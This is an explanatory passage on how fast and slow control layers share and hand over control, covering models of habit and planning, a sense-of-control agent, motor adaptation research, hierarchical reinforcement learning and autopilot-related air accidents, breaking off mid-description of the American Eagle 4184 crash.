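In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a rule for choosing between planning and habit. Each system estimates the value of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. A planner can make good estimates from little experience, but each step it looks ahead adds error. A habit learner needs more experience, but then it can use its stored values without calculating anything.

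Suppose that after 100 lever presses, the variance of a rat's estimate is 0.04 for the planner and 0.09 for the habit learner, so the planner is in control. After 500 presses, the habit learner's variance might fall to 0.02, while calculation errors keep the planner's at 0.04. Control would then pass to the habit learner, as it seemed to in Adams's devaluation experiment.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested a related rule in 2014, in which reliability depends on recent prediction errors. The planner makes errors about which situation will follow an action, while the habit learner makes errors about the reward. As people made sequences of choices in a brain scanner, activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex varied with the model's estimates of reliability. This supports the idea that the brain tracks reliability, but it doesn't show that these regions transfer control. This interpretation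 also depends on the model's division of choices into planning and habit, which is disputed for tasks of this kind.

Fard and Trappenberg (2017), in *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, used a simpler rule for a simulated arm with two joints. The habit system controls the first two steps of every reach because habits are fast. From the third step, it keeps control if its latest reward prediction error, δ, is less than 1. Otherwise the planner takes over. As written, the rule would also leave the habit system in control after a large negative error, when the reward is far below what was expected, so it makes more sense to apply the limit to the absolute value of δ. The rule also doesn't take the planner's reliability into account, so the planner gets control even if both systems are unreliable, whereas the rule of Daw and colleagues would compare them.

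### An agent with a sense of control

An agent's *sense of control* is its running estimate of how well its actions produce the results it predicted. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer agent that uses this estimate to decide when to change strategy. The agent plays a spaceship game much like the one in Heinrich's gaze studies.

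The fast layer pulls the ship towards a goal position like a damped spring. It predicts each movement, and when something pushes the ship off course, it shifts the goal position to compensate. The slow layer runs on ACT-R, a framework that models thought with stored memories and if-then rules. It chooses goals from the *action field*, a list of actions that suit the current situation.

Each layer has its own sense of control. The fast layer updates the low-level sense, s_L, by

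s_L(t) = s_L(t−1) + K[p − s_L(t−1)]

where p scores how closely the latest movement matched the intended one. The score comes from a normal curve centred on the intended movement. K sets how much the latest score counts. If K is 0.5 and every movement scores zero, a low-level sense of 0.9 falls to 0.45, then 0.23, then 0.11.

A wider normal curve has a lower peak, so the width limits how high a movement can score. With a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect movement would score only about 0.4. The designer therefore has to choose the width and the threshold for changing strategy together.

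The slow layer updates the high-level sense, s_H, every 50 milliseconds:

- if s_L is above s_H, s_H rises by 0.1
- if s_L is more than 0.1 below s_H, s_H falls by 0.1
- otherwise, s_H stays the same.

When s_H falls below a fixed threshold, the slow layer picks a new goal from the action field. It then stops monitoring for 300 milliseconds. Without this pause, the low value left by the old strategy could make the agent abandon the new one before it had any effect.

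If the agent has tried every action in the field, it generates the same list again, so it can cycle through strategies that have already failed. Kahl and colleagues suggest, but did not build, an alternative in which a very low high-level sense could make the agent change how it evaluates goals and consider ones it had ruled out.

### How long the agent takes to react

Suppose the high-level sense is 0.9 when low-level control collapses to 0.1. The high-level sense then falls by 0.1 every 50 milliseconds. The table shows when it first drops below each threshold the researchers tested, and how far a cyclist riding at five metres a second would travel in that time.

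| Threshold | Time to trigger a new strategy | Distance travelled by the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 150 ms | 0.75 m |
| 0.5 | 250 ms | 1.25 m |
| 0.3 | 350 ms | 1.75 m |

The real delay is longer, because the low-level sense also takes time to fall and the new strategy takes time to work. If a new problem starts just after a change of strategy, the pause can add up to 300 milliseconds.

The delay keeps the agent from overreacting. If control collapses for only 100 milliseconds, the high-level sense drops to 0.7, then recovers without crossing any threshold. In this agent, Goschke's dilemma is therefore partly a matter of how high the threshold is set. A high threshold catches real problems sooner but also triggers more unnecessary changes.

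The fixed steps have two less useful effects. A complete loss of control triggers a new strategy no sooner than a moderate loss, because a low-level sense of 0.4 would also bring the high-level sense below 0.7 in 150 milliseconds. Some lasting problems also never trigger a change. If the low-level sense stays at 0.45, the high-level sense stops falling at 0.5, because the gap is then less than 0.1, so an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would keep its strategy indefinitely.

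### Sixty simulations

Kahl and colleagues tested the agent in six situations. One had obstacles but no disturbance, one had a marked sideways push, one had random pushes, and three had unmarked pushes that differed in strength and in how much time the agent had to react. They compared ten settings. One used only the fast layer, and the other nine used both layers, each combining a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 with a K value of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In these simulations, K also set the weight of the fast layer's automatic compensation relative to the slow layer's strategy, with 0.5 weighting them equally.

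The balanced setting of 0.5 gave the fewest crashes. Higher thresholds led to more strategy changes but not fewer crashes. A higher K led to fewer strategy changes but not necessarily more crashes. The strategy changes fell because the agent increasingly ignored the slow layer.

The 60 simulations tested each of ten settings only once in each of six situations, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the ranking, especially in the situation with random pushes. Raising K both gave the fast layer more influence and made the low-level sense respond faster, so we can't tell from the simulations which change affected the number of crashes. The comparison between using both layers and using only the fast layer has a similar problem, because the fast-layer-only runs recalculated K continuously while the two-layer runs kept it fixed.

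Both senses of control tended to be higher 600 milliseconds after a change of strategy than 150 milliseconds before it. Kahl and colleagues take this as a sign that the sense of control helps the agent adapt. But the agent changes strategy when its high-level sense is unusually low, so we would expect some recovery even if the new strategy were no better. A fairer test would repeat the same runs without letting the agent change strategy, and compare the recovery in the two sets of runs.

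The agent also had a higher sense of control when the threshold was higher, although it was no safer. The equations help explain this. The low-level sense measures only whether the ship moves as intended, so it is perfect even if that movement is towards an obstacle. The high-level sense is calculated only from the low-level sense, although in principle it should also reflect progress towards the goal.

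One remedy is to include what is at stake. Heinrich describes a 2026 study by Österdiekhoff and colleagues in which an agent had two tasks running at once but could see and control only one at a time. It decided when to switch using its prediction error and its *need for control*, which is how much better it would do by acting as well as possible than by doing nothing. In nearly all conditions, agents with this version of the sense of control did better than agents without it, and better than people. The need for control is close to the expected benefit in Shenhav's rule, but it leaves out the effort that control takes.

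### What changes people's sense of control

People's sense of control depends partly on what others tell them about their performance. In a 2025 experiment by Giersiepen and colleagues, which Heinrich summarises, 50 people tried to keep a spaceship on a path. The experimenters varied how noisy the steering was. They also gave feedback after each trial and secretly controlled whether it was positive or negative.

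People felt less in control when the steering was noisier. Positive feedback raised their sense of control and negative feedback lowered it, but negative feedback had a stronger effect. These effects also varied in strength with people's general beliefs about control and with symptoms of depression. Someone who relies on their sense of control to decide whether to change strategy could therefore abandon a good one because of misleading criticism.

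Heinrich's third study looked at how this feeling changes from one trial to the next. Twenty-six people played a version of the spaceship game in which they could not steer while the ship was drifting. Obstacles appeared only in these drift sections, so players had to choose a safe place to enter each one. They could not fix a bad choice with a fast correction. Each trial had four drift sections and ended early if the ship crashed. Before each trial, players rated how well they expected to do, and afterwards they rated how much control they had felt, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

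Participants felt more in control when they had expected to do well and when they completed more sections, and less in control when they crashed. Each extra point of felt control on one trial went with an expectation about a third of a point higher on the next.

Heinrich and his co-authors modelled the rating as a weighted average of an earlier belief and new evidence:

predicted rating = (previous rating + wN) / (1 + w)

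N is the number of sections completed. The weight w depends on N, on whether the player crashed, and on how strongly that player reacts to results. The predictions were typically off by 0.87 points, which is hard to judge without a simpler model for comparison. Some players gave results much more weight than others, but neither their success rates nor their personality scores explained the difference.

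The formula combines numbers on different scales, since ratings go up to 7 but N goes up only to 4. If w is 1 and the previous rating was 6, completing all four sections gives a predicted rating of 5. The formula therefore predicts that a perfect trial would lower a confident player's sense of control, unless the researchers first put both numbers on the same scale. The weight also doesn't depend on how surprising the result was. Heinrich acknowledges this and notes that the model missed some sudden shifts, such as when a player succeeded after a crash.

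Heinrich also argues that people's sense of control withstands moderate disturbance, then drops sharply past a threshold. This fits the design of Kahl's agent, but the evidence is thin. In the six-person gaze experiment, control ratings fell significantly at only one increase in steering noise, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. Participants' chance of finishing a run also first fell significantly at that increase, so their ratings may have followed how well they were doing.

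### An agent that stopped planning when it was unsure

Heinrich's fourth study used the data from the same 26 people to test an ACT-R agent. The agent predicts how far each drift section will push the ship, using

predicted push = aI + b

where I is the position of a red bar that warns of the push. After each section, the agent uses its prediction error e to adjust a and b. It also updates its uncertainty, σ, which becomes 0.9σ + 0.1e² but can't fall below a set minimum.

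When σ is 0.8 or less, the agent simulates the ship's path from several entry points and picks the one with the lowest collision risk. In the original version, when σ was higher, the agent instead chose an entry point from the predicted push and a safety margin of k√σ, without considering the obstacles. With the fitted values of k = 109 pixels and a starting σ of 2, the first margin was about 154 pixels in a corridor 714 pixels wide. Even with perfect predictions, σ would take nine drift sections to fall below 0.8.

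The researchers then removed the fallback and refitted the agent to the human data. The table compares both versions with people's results on trials not used for fitting. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

| | People | Agent with fallback | Agent without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before entry positions settled | 9 | 44 | 14 |
| Trials with no section completed | 29.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |
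| Trials with all four sections completed | 24.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Average sections completed per trial | 1.77 | 1.65 | 1.53 |

The agent with the fallback took much longer than the agent without it to settle on where to enter the drift sections, but it did not stop learning. Its chance of completing a trial rose at the same estimated rate, and it completed slightly more sections on average. Heinrich concludes that the fallback severely impaired learning, because an agent that makes no predictions gets no prediction errors to learn from, but these results support a weaker conclusion.

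The explanation is also doubtful. The fallback formula still uses the predicted push, and the agent still compares that prediction with what happened, so it could learn how far the ship would drift. It could not so easily learn which entry points suited which obstacles, because it had chosen the entry points without considering the obstacles. The study's manuscript similarly notes that the fallback stored memories that were of little use later.

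The second round of fitting also changed other settings. For example, the rate at which the agent learned which of its rules worked rose from 0.08 to 0.23, so removing the fallback may not explain the whole improvement from 44 trials to 14.

Both versions also learn more slowly when uncertain, because the agent divides its basic learning rate by 1 + σ. In the version with the fallback, this gives a rate of 0.12 when σ is 2 and 0.28 when σ is 0.3. Learning slowly makes sense if the observations are noisy, but an agent that is uncertain because it has little experience should usually learn more from each new observation. The slower learning may be one reason people still settled sooner than the agent without the fallback.

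### Handing over when confidence is low

The two agents responded to low confidence in opposite ways. In Kahl and colleagues' agent, the slow layer intervened when the fast layer did poorly. Heinrich's agent planned less when the slow layer's predictions were uncertain. Both responses can be sensible, but low confidence in one controller is a good reason to hand over only if another is likely to do better. The fallback in Heinrich's agent was simpler than planning, but it ignored the obstacles, so it wasn't clearly safer.

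After handing over control, a planner can also keep predicting what will happen while another controller acts, and use its errors to improve. This works best for things that would happen whatever the agent did, such as the size of the drift, and less well for the results of actions the agent never takes, because the agent doesn't find out whether they would have succeeded.

Some learning therefore requires acting on uncertain predictions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the spaceship game, a crash ends only one trial, so trying a rough plan does little harm. A cyclist beside a cliff could die from a mistake, and so has more reason to slow down or get off and walk.

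Kahl and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low sense of control could switch to a safer way of operating, tell a human partner or ask for help. Any of these has to happen in time. If the robot takes 350 milliseconds to detect the problem and its partner takes two seconds to respond, the robot needs at least 2.35 seconds of warning. With less warning, the fast layer has to control the robot alone until help arrives, even if its confidence is low.

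## What happens when both layers learn?

Learning in one layer changes the conditions in which the other learns. A layer that acts fast does not necessarily learn fast. Suppose a cyclist's handlebars twist a few degrees in a fall. The rider's quick corrections still begin within a tenth of a second of each bump, but they may take many turns to adapt to the new steering. The rider takes longer to decide where to steer, but may learn after a single wobble that aiming a little to the left helps.

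Studies of reaching often find that the slow planning layer learns faster than the fast correcting layer. Psychologists call a deliberate change of aim *explicit adaptation*, and an automatic change *implicit adaptation* or recalibration.

### Two rates of learning

Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explained adaptation with two processes, one that learns and forgets quickly (q) and one that learns and forgets slowly (s). From one reach to the next, they change by

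q(n+1) = A_q q(n) + B_q e(n)

s(n+1) = A_s s(n) + B_s e(n)

The error e(n) is the disturbance minus the total compensation, q(n) + s(n). Each A is the share of past learning a process keeps, and each B is the share of the latest error it corrects. The values that best fitted people's reaches were A_q = 0.59, B_q = 0.21, A_s = 0.992 and B_s = 0.02. The quick process therefore corrects 21 per cent of an error after one reach but loses 41 per cent of what it learned. The slow process corrects 2 per cent but loses less than 1 per cent.

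Suppose a robot pushes the hand sideways with a force of 1. The first error is 1, so q becomes 0.21 and s becomes 0.02. The next error is 0.77, so q becomes 0.59 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.77 = 0.29. The table continues the calculation through a long period of practice, a short reversal of the force, and a period with no error.

| Stage | Quick process | Slow process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 reach | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
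| After 2 reaches | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| After long practice | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| After 1 reach with the force reversed | −0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| After 4 reaches with the force reversed | −0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| After 1 reach without error | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After 8 reaches without error | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| After 50 reaches without error | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

After four reversed reaches, the two processes cancel each other, so the adaptation seems to have gone. Once there is no error to learn from, the quick process fades and the old adaptation returns. The model also predicts *savings*, meaning that people relearn faster than they first learned. If the original force came back after the four reversed reaches, compensation would rise to 0.43 after one reach, compared with 0.23 the first time.

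Smith and colleagues tested the predicted return with 14 people. After training, they reversed the force for 15 reaches. The robot then held the hand within 0.6 millimetres of a straight path, which removed almost all error, and measured how hard people pushed sideways. At first, people didn't push against the original force. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, they began to push as if that force had returned, then the push slowly faded. With 15 reversed reaches, the equations give a peak of about a quarter of full compensation. A model with a single learning rate predicts no return.

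The experiment is good evidence for two rates of learning but not for two layers. Smith and colleagues point out that the fast and slow processes could learn side by side from the same error, or the fast one could learn from the error and train the slow one. Both arrangements can produce the same behaviour. A single synapse might even change at two rates.

Alternatively, people may store a separate memory for each situation and infer which situation they are in. *Structuring the World*, a 2026 review, describes theories of this kind that account for both savings and the return of old adaptation. On this view, removing the error would leave people unsure which force to expect, and the better-practised memory could partly return.

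### A strategy that stops working

Strategy and recalibration can also work against each other. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), Mazzoni and Krakauer had people move a cursor to one of eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart in a circle. They then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. After two large misses, they explained the rotation to one group and told them how to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

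The strategy worked at once, but as people continued, the cursor drifted from the proper target towards the one they were aiming at. They found this frustrating and could not explain it.

The drift makes sense if recalibration responds to a different error from the one people are trying to remove. Let r be the rotation, x_e the deliberate change of aim and x_i the automatic change in the hand's direction. Then

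target error = r − x_e − x_i

prediction error = r − x_i

The target error is the angle between the cursor and the target. The prediction error is the angle between the cursor and the point where the person aimed, which is where a forward model would predict the cursor to go. With a 45-degree rotation and a perfect strategy, the target error starts at zero but the prediction error starts at 45 degrees. If recalibration then turns the hand a further 10 degrees, the prediction error falls to 35 degrees, but the cursor misses the target by 10 degrees in the direction opposite to the rotation.

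People missed by about 19 degrees instead of 45 when told to stop using the strategy, so a large part of the adaptation had happened automatically. The adaptation continued for a while after the rotation ended. A lingering strategy is unlikely to explain this, because people who used the same strategy without any rotation went back to normal within one movement.

Over the first 24 movements, the group with a strategy recalibrated about as fast as the group without one. But the comparison involved only 18 people, and by the end the group with the strategy had adapted less. So it is safer to conclude that a strategy didn't stop recalibration than that it had no effect on it.

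*Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* describes a division of labour that would produce this conflict. Explicit learning serves the goal, while implicit learning keeps the chosen movement accurate. An accurate movement usually reaches the goal too, but here the person had deliberately chosen to move in the wrong direction, so making the movement more accurate spoiled the result.

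With longer training, however, performance began to improve again after about 100 trials, as *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* reported in 2011. People changed their strategy to offset the drift and eventually brought the cursor back to the target.

### Asking people where they aim

Mazzoni and Krakauer had to infer recalibration from people's misses. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, measured the strategy directly. They surrounded each target with numbered marks and, before every reach, asked people which mark they would aim at. Subtracting the reported aim from the hand's direction gave an estimate of implicit adaptation.

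Nobody told these participants about the 45-degree rotation. They tried widely different aims at first and then made smaller changes, while implicit adaptation grew slowly. After 320 reaches, it averaged 34 degrees for people who saw the cursor throughout each movement and 26 degrees for those who saw only where it ended up. As implicit adaptation grew, people aimed closer to the target to keep the cursor on it. For example, if implicit adaptation turns the hand by 10 degrees, people have to aim 35 degrees away from the target to make up the rest, but if it grows to 30 degrees, they have to aim only 15 degrees away.

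McDougle, Bond and Taylor, in *Explicit and Implicit Processes Constitute the Fast and Slow Processes of Sensorimotor Learning* (2015), then compared these reports with the model of Smith and colleagues. Ten people practised with a 45-degree rotation for 200 reaches, then with the opposite rotation for 20. Their reported aim behaved much like the model's fast process, switching direction soon after the reversal, while implicit adaptation behaved roughly like the slow process. The planning layer, though slower to act, therefore learned faster than the correcting layer.

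Implicit adaptation matched the slow process imperfectly, falling more during the reversal and returning more strongly afterwards. McDougle and colleagues concluded that implicit adaptation probably has more than one component.

Ruttle, ’t Hart and Henriques (2021), in *Implicit motor learning within three trials*, question whether implicit adaptation is slow. They had 47 people alternate between reaches with a rotated cursor and reaches with no cursor, which showed how much adaptation remained without feedback. This remaining adaptation levelled off at about 15 degrees within three rotated reaches. When they fitted the two-process model to the same people's data, its slow process took 74 rotated reaches to level off.

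The two methods measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Subtracting the reported aim counts any gap between the reported and actual aim as implicit adaptation, and Taylor and colleagues suspected such gaps early in training. Slow learning is therefore a common finding about recalibration but not a defining property of it.

More practice doesn't make the strategy unnecessary either. Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five consecutive days, and implicit adaptation still levelled off (*Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*).

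Some evidence from patients suggests that the two rates of learning can change separately. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* (2024) compared patients with healthy people in a task much like the one Smith and colleagues used, and found that the disease affected only the fast process. This supports a real difference between the processes, although the researchers had to infer both from a model of people's behaviour.

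### Do strategy and recalibration compete?

If both kinds of learning respond to the target error, a better strategy should leave less error for recalibration to correct. Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, make this argument. They describe implicit adaptation with the same kind of equation as each process in the earlier model, where a is the share it keeps and b the share of the error it corrects. After long practice, learning and forgetting balance, and the two possible errors give different results:

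competition (target error): x_i = p(r − x_e)

independence (prediction error): x_i = pr

In both equations, p = b/(1 − a + b), so if a is 0.98 and b is 0.02, p is 0.5. Suppose people change their aim by 10 degrees for a 30-degree rotation and by 40 degrees for a 60-degree rotation. Implicit adaptation is then 10 degrees in both cases with competition, but rises from 15 to 30 degrees with independence.

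In an earlier experiment that Albert and colleagues reanalysed, implicit adaptation was indeed about 10 degrees for rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees, and the change of aim grew almost as much as the rotation. Albert and colleagues then tested 37 people with a rotation that increased to 60 degrees in four steps. Their change of aim grew only about 56 per cent as much as the rotation, and implicit adaptation increased with each step, as the competition equation predicts.

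In a third dataset, increasing the rotation from 60 to 90 degrees made people change their aim by another 53 degrees. That left less target error for recalibration, and implicit adaptation fell. Together, the three patterns would be hard to explain if implicit adaptation always grew in proportion to the rotation.

One problem is that Albert and colleagues calculated the strategy by subtracting implicit adaptation from total adaptation, so an overestimate of one would automatically produce an underestimate of the other. Their predictions were nearly the same when they used total adaptation instead of the calculated strategy. But 't Hart and colleagues measured the strategy and implicit adaptation separately and didn't find the expected relation between them.

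Chen and Taylor, in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation* (2026), looked for reasons why separate measures of changes in aim and implicit adaptation don't add up to total adaptation. Implicit adaptation is strongest near where a person has been aiming, so a test at the target itself can miss some of it, and part of it fades within a minute. In a study of 58 people that allowed for both effects, the measures still didn't add up exactly, but people who changed their aim more showed less implicit adaptation.

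This trade-off is consistent with the competition account but doesn't prove it. The same trade-off would appear if people adjusted their aim to correct whatever error recalibration had left, even if their strategy had no influence on recalibration. Mazzoni and Krakauer's drift is also a problem for the simplest version of the competition account, because a perfect strategy leaves no target error to start the drift. Albert and colleagues accept that prediction errors also matter when people aim at visible landmarks.

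Zhang, Wu and Wei (2026) present the latest challenge in *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning*. They argue that recalibration responds to the difference between where people aimed their hand and where they perceive it to be. People perceive their hand's position by combining the cursor, the feeling of the arm and the intended movement, giving more weight to the more reliable sources. Since people tend to look near where they are aiming, a large rotation puts the cursor further from their gaze, where they see it less clearly.

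Suppose the other cues put the hand exactly where the person aimed. A cursor 30 degrees away with a weight of one-fifth then produces a perceived error of 6 degrees, and so does a cursor 60 degrees away with a weight of one-tenth. Implicit adaptation could therefore stay the same as the rotation grows, without any competition.

The accounts are best compared early in learning, because people have not yet reduced the target error. In data that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, early implicit adaptation was about the same for rotations from 15 to 90 degrees, although the early target error was much larger for the larger rotations. Their model explained 71 per cent of the variation in implicit adaptation, compared with 18 per cent for a model that used target error. However, the perceived error was estimated by fitting the model, not measured directly. People's misjudgements of their hand position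 did correlate with their implicit adaptation, which gives the idea some independent support.

### Automatic changes of aim

Part of the confusion may come from treating all unconscious learning as one process. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, distinguish recalibration from *implicit aiming*, in which people change the direction they choose without realising it.

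To isolate implicit aiming, the experimenters changed the rotation gradually and showed the cursor 1.5 seconds after each movement, a delay that almost eliminates recalibration. When they later told people to reach straight for the target, the hand still went 10 to 14 degrees to one side. This effect depended on what people believed. It was about 9 degrees larger if the experimenters had warned them that repeated movements can bias the hand, and about 6 degrees smaller if they had described the coming rotation. People seem to have kept correcting whatever part of the error they attributed to their own bodies.

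The two implicit processes also differed when people learned the same thing twice, with implicit aiming becoming faster the second time and recalibration becoming weaker. *Adaptation response to pitch shift during speech is attenuated upon relearning*, from early 2026, reports a similar weakening when people adapt again to an artificial change in the pitch of their own voice. Smith and colleagues' model predicts faster relearning, so it can't describe recalibration alone.

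Wang and colleagues therefore propose dividing motor learning by whether it helps select an action or carry it out, instead of by whether it is conscious. This would put implicit aiming in the slow layer with deliberate strategy, even though people are unaware of the aiming.

### Old experience and new skills

As Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants recalibrated, the same aim sent the cursor to a different place. Artificial agents have the same problem in *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where an upper policy sets subgoals, a lower policy chooses actions to reach them, and both learn from rewards.

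Suppose the upper policy commands a walking robot to move two metres north. Early in training, the robot moves only half a metre. After practice, the same command moves it two metres. If the upper policy keeps learning from the early records, it will underestimate what the command now does. Researchers call this changing relation between a command and its result *non-stationarity*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the upper policy's data mix the effects of its own choices with changes in the lower policy.

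The simplest remedy would be to discard the old records, but the upper policy has few to spare. If it gives one command for every ten actions, 1,000 actions produce only 100 records of a command and its result.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a method called HIRO that keeps the records but changes the commands in them. For each record, it looks for the command that would make the current lower policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. If the actions were a₁, a₂ and so on, in states s₁, s₂ and so on, it chooses the command g that gives the largest value of

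P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Suppose one of the robot's records contains two actions. Given the command "two metres", the current lower policy would take them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so the product is 0.02. Given "half a metre", the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, and the product is 0.42. HIRO would therefore relabel the record as a command to move half a metre. The upper policy could then learn from the old movement without associating it with a command that now produces a different one.

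In the experiments, this correction worked significantly better than using the old records unchanged. The researchers also tried training the lower policy for two million steps and then freezing it while the upper policy learned. Freezing removes the non-stationarity but stops the lower policy from improving when the robot reaches unfamiliar parts of its environment.

A related method, HAC, replaces the original command with the state the agent reached. For example, a failed attempt to move two metres becomes a successful attempt to move half a metre. This gives the upper policy a stable target, because it learns as if the lower policy always succeeds. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that the replacement command fits what the old lower policy did, which may differ from what the current one would do. The paper keeps HIRO's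 approach and adds a learned model of the environment to limit errors that accumulate over a series of actions.

More recent work tries to prevent the problem as well as correct it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes learning the parts separately as the straightforward approach. A common version first trains a set of lower-level behaviours, called *options*, while the upper policy chooses among them at random. The overview also suggests that a large language model in the upper role could use the information in its prompt to adjust to a changing set of options without retraining.

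*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) instead trains the parts together but limits how much each option's learning depends on the upper policy and on the other options. This reduces non-stationarity without freezing any part, although the upper policy still has to adjust as the options improve.

The lower policy faces a changing situation too. In the equations of *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the lower level's situation depends partly on the upper policy, which chooses the next subgoal. With more levels, changes can also feed back on themselves. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) analyses a swarm in which learning by individual drones changes the information that a coordinating level receives. That level then changes its policy and sends back a signal that alters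 how fast the drones learn. The paper looks for limits on how much each level can disturb the others, because otherwise a small change at the bottom could keep growing as it passes around the loop.

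## How can good compensation hide a failing plan?

A good fast layer keeps the tracking error small until it has nothing left to correct with. A cyclist in a strengthening crosswind, for example, stays on line by leaning further, and leaves the line only when leaning no longer helps. A robot that needs 2.35 seconds of warning before it can hand over control therefore can't rely on the tracking error to provide it.

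### Ten minutes without an error

Suppose a fast layer can push with a force of at most 10 units, and a disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute. For simplicity, let the tracking error be the part of the disturbance that the fast layer fails to cancel.

| Minute | Disturbance | Effort of the fast layer | Effort still available | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
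| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

After ten minutes the fast layer is *saturated*, meaning that it is already pushing as hard as it can, and the error grows for as long as the disturbance does. A slow layer that monitors only the error gets its first sign of trouble after that point, when the fast layer can no longer hold things steady while the slow layer looks for a new plan. A slow layer that monitors effort can detect the trend from the first minute and estimate how long it has:

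time left = (limit − effort) / (growth in effort per minute)

At minute 4, this gives (10 − 4)/1 = 6 minutes. If a new plan takes four minutes to find and carry out, the slow layer has to start by minute 6. If it waits for an error and starts at minute 11, the error will have reached 5 before the new plan takes effect.

Kahl and colleagues' agent would not change strategy until its fast layer saturates, whatever threshold it uses, because its sense of control stays high until then. Tracking bounds have a related weakness, because they hold only while the machine has force to spare for corrections.

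### Wind-up

Saturation can also cause trouble after the disturbance has eased. Many controllers add up past errors and push in proportion to the total, which removes small errors that would otherwise persist. When such a controller saturates, the total keeps growing even though the push can't, which engineers call *integrator wind-up*.

Suppose a controller adds each minute's error to a running total and pushes with a force equal to that total, up to a limit of 10. At first the disturbance and the total are both 10, so the error is zero. The disturbance then rises to 12 for five minutes. The error is 2 in each of those minutes, so the total climbs to 20 while the push stays at 10. When the disturbance falls to 8, a push of 8 would cancel it. But the controller keeps pushing with 10 until the total has come down from 20 to 8, which takes six minutes at 2 units a minute. If the total had stopped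 growing at 10, the overshoot would have lasted one minute. Designers therefore often make a controller stop adding up errors while its push is at the limit.

A slow layer that monitors only the error would register the overshoot as a new disturbance from the opposite side. It might then change the plan to deal with a problem that the fast layer is causing.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed.

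With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not control the rudder. Instead, it turned the control wheel to the left, which moves the wing panels that roll the aircraft. It could turn the wheel at most about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel (effort) | Bank (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
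| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

By 10:13:10 the autopilot had used seven-eighths of the wheel movement available to it, but the wings were still within about 3 degrees of level. At 10:14:50 the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed the remaining correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft left the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

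The crew could have seen the wheel turning, but the captain didn't have his hands on it and it wasn't among the things he regularly checked. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. The captain saw the airspeed falling and concentrated on that. The autopilot's correction was making the airspeed fall faster, because holding the wings level without the rudder made the aircraft slip sideways, which increased its drag.

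The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But masking explains only the first part of the accident. The wings passed level at 10:13:58, and for the next 52 seconds the growing bank was visible on an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator. The captain said he knew the aircraft had begun to bank, but he apparently didn't realise how far. Once the aircraft was in cloud, the pilots thought their attitude instruments had failed, when they had actually become disoriented.

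The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The procedure in his training manual was to trim the rudder after an engine failure and then disengage the autopilot. They also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the captain had been alert to the situation as it developed.

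### American Eagle Flight 4184

Nine years later, a twin-propeller ATR 72 airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing 68 people. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the aircraft had been in a holding pattern for 39 minutes and had probably flown in and out of freezing drizzle and rain. Inflatable strips along the front of the wings broke off ice that formed there. But a ridge of ice built up between the strips and the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft.

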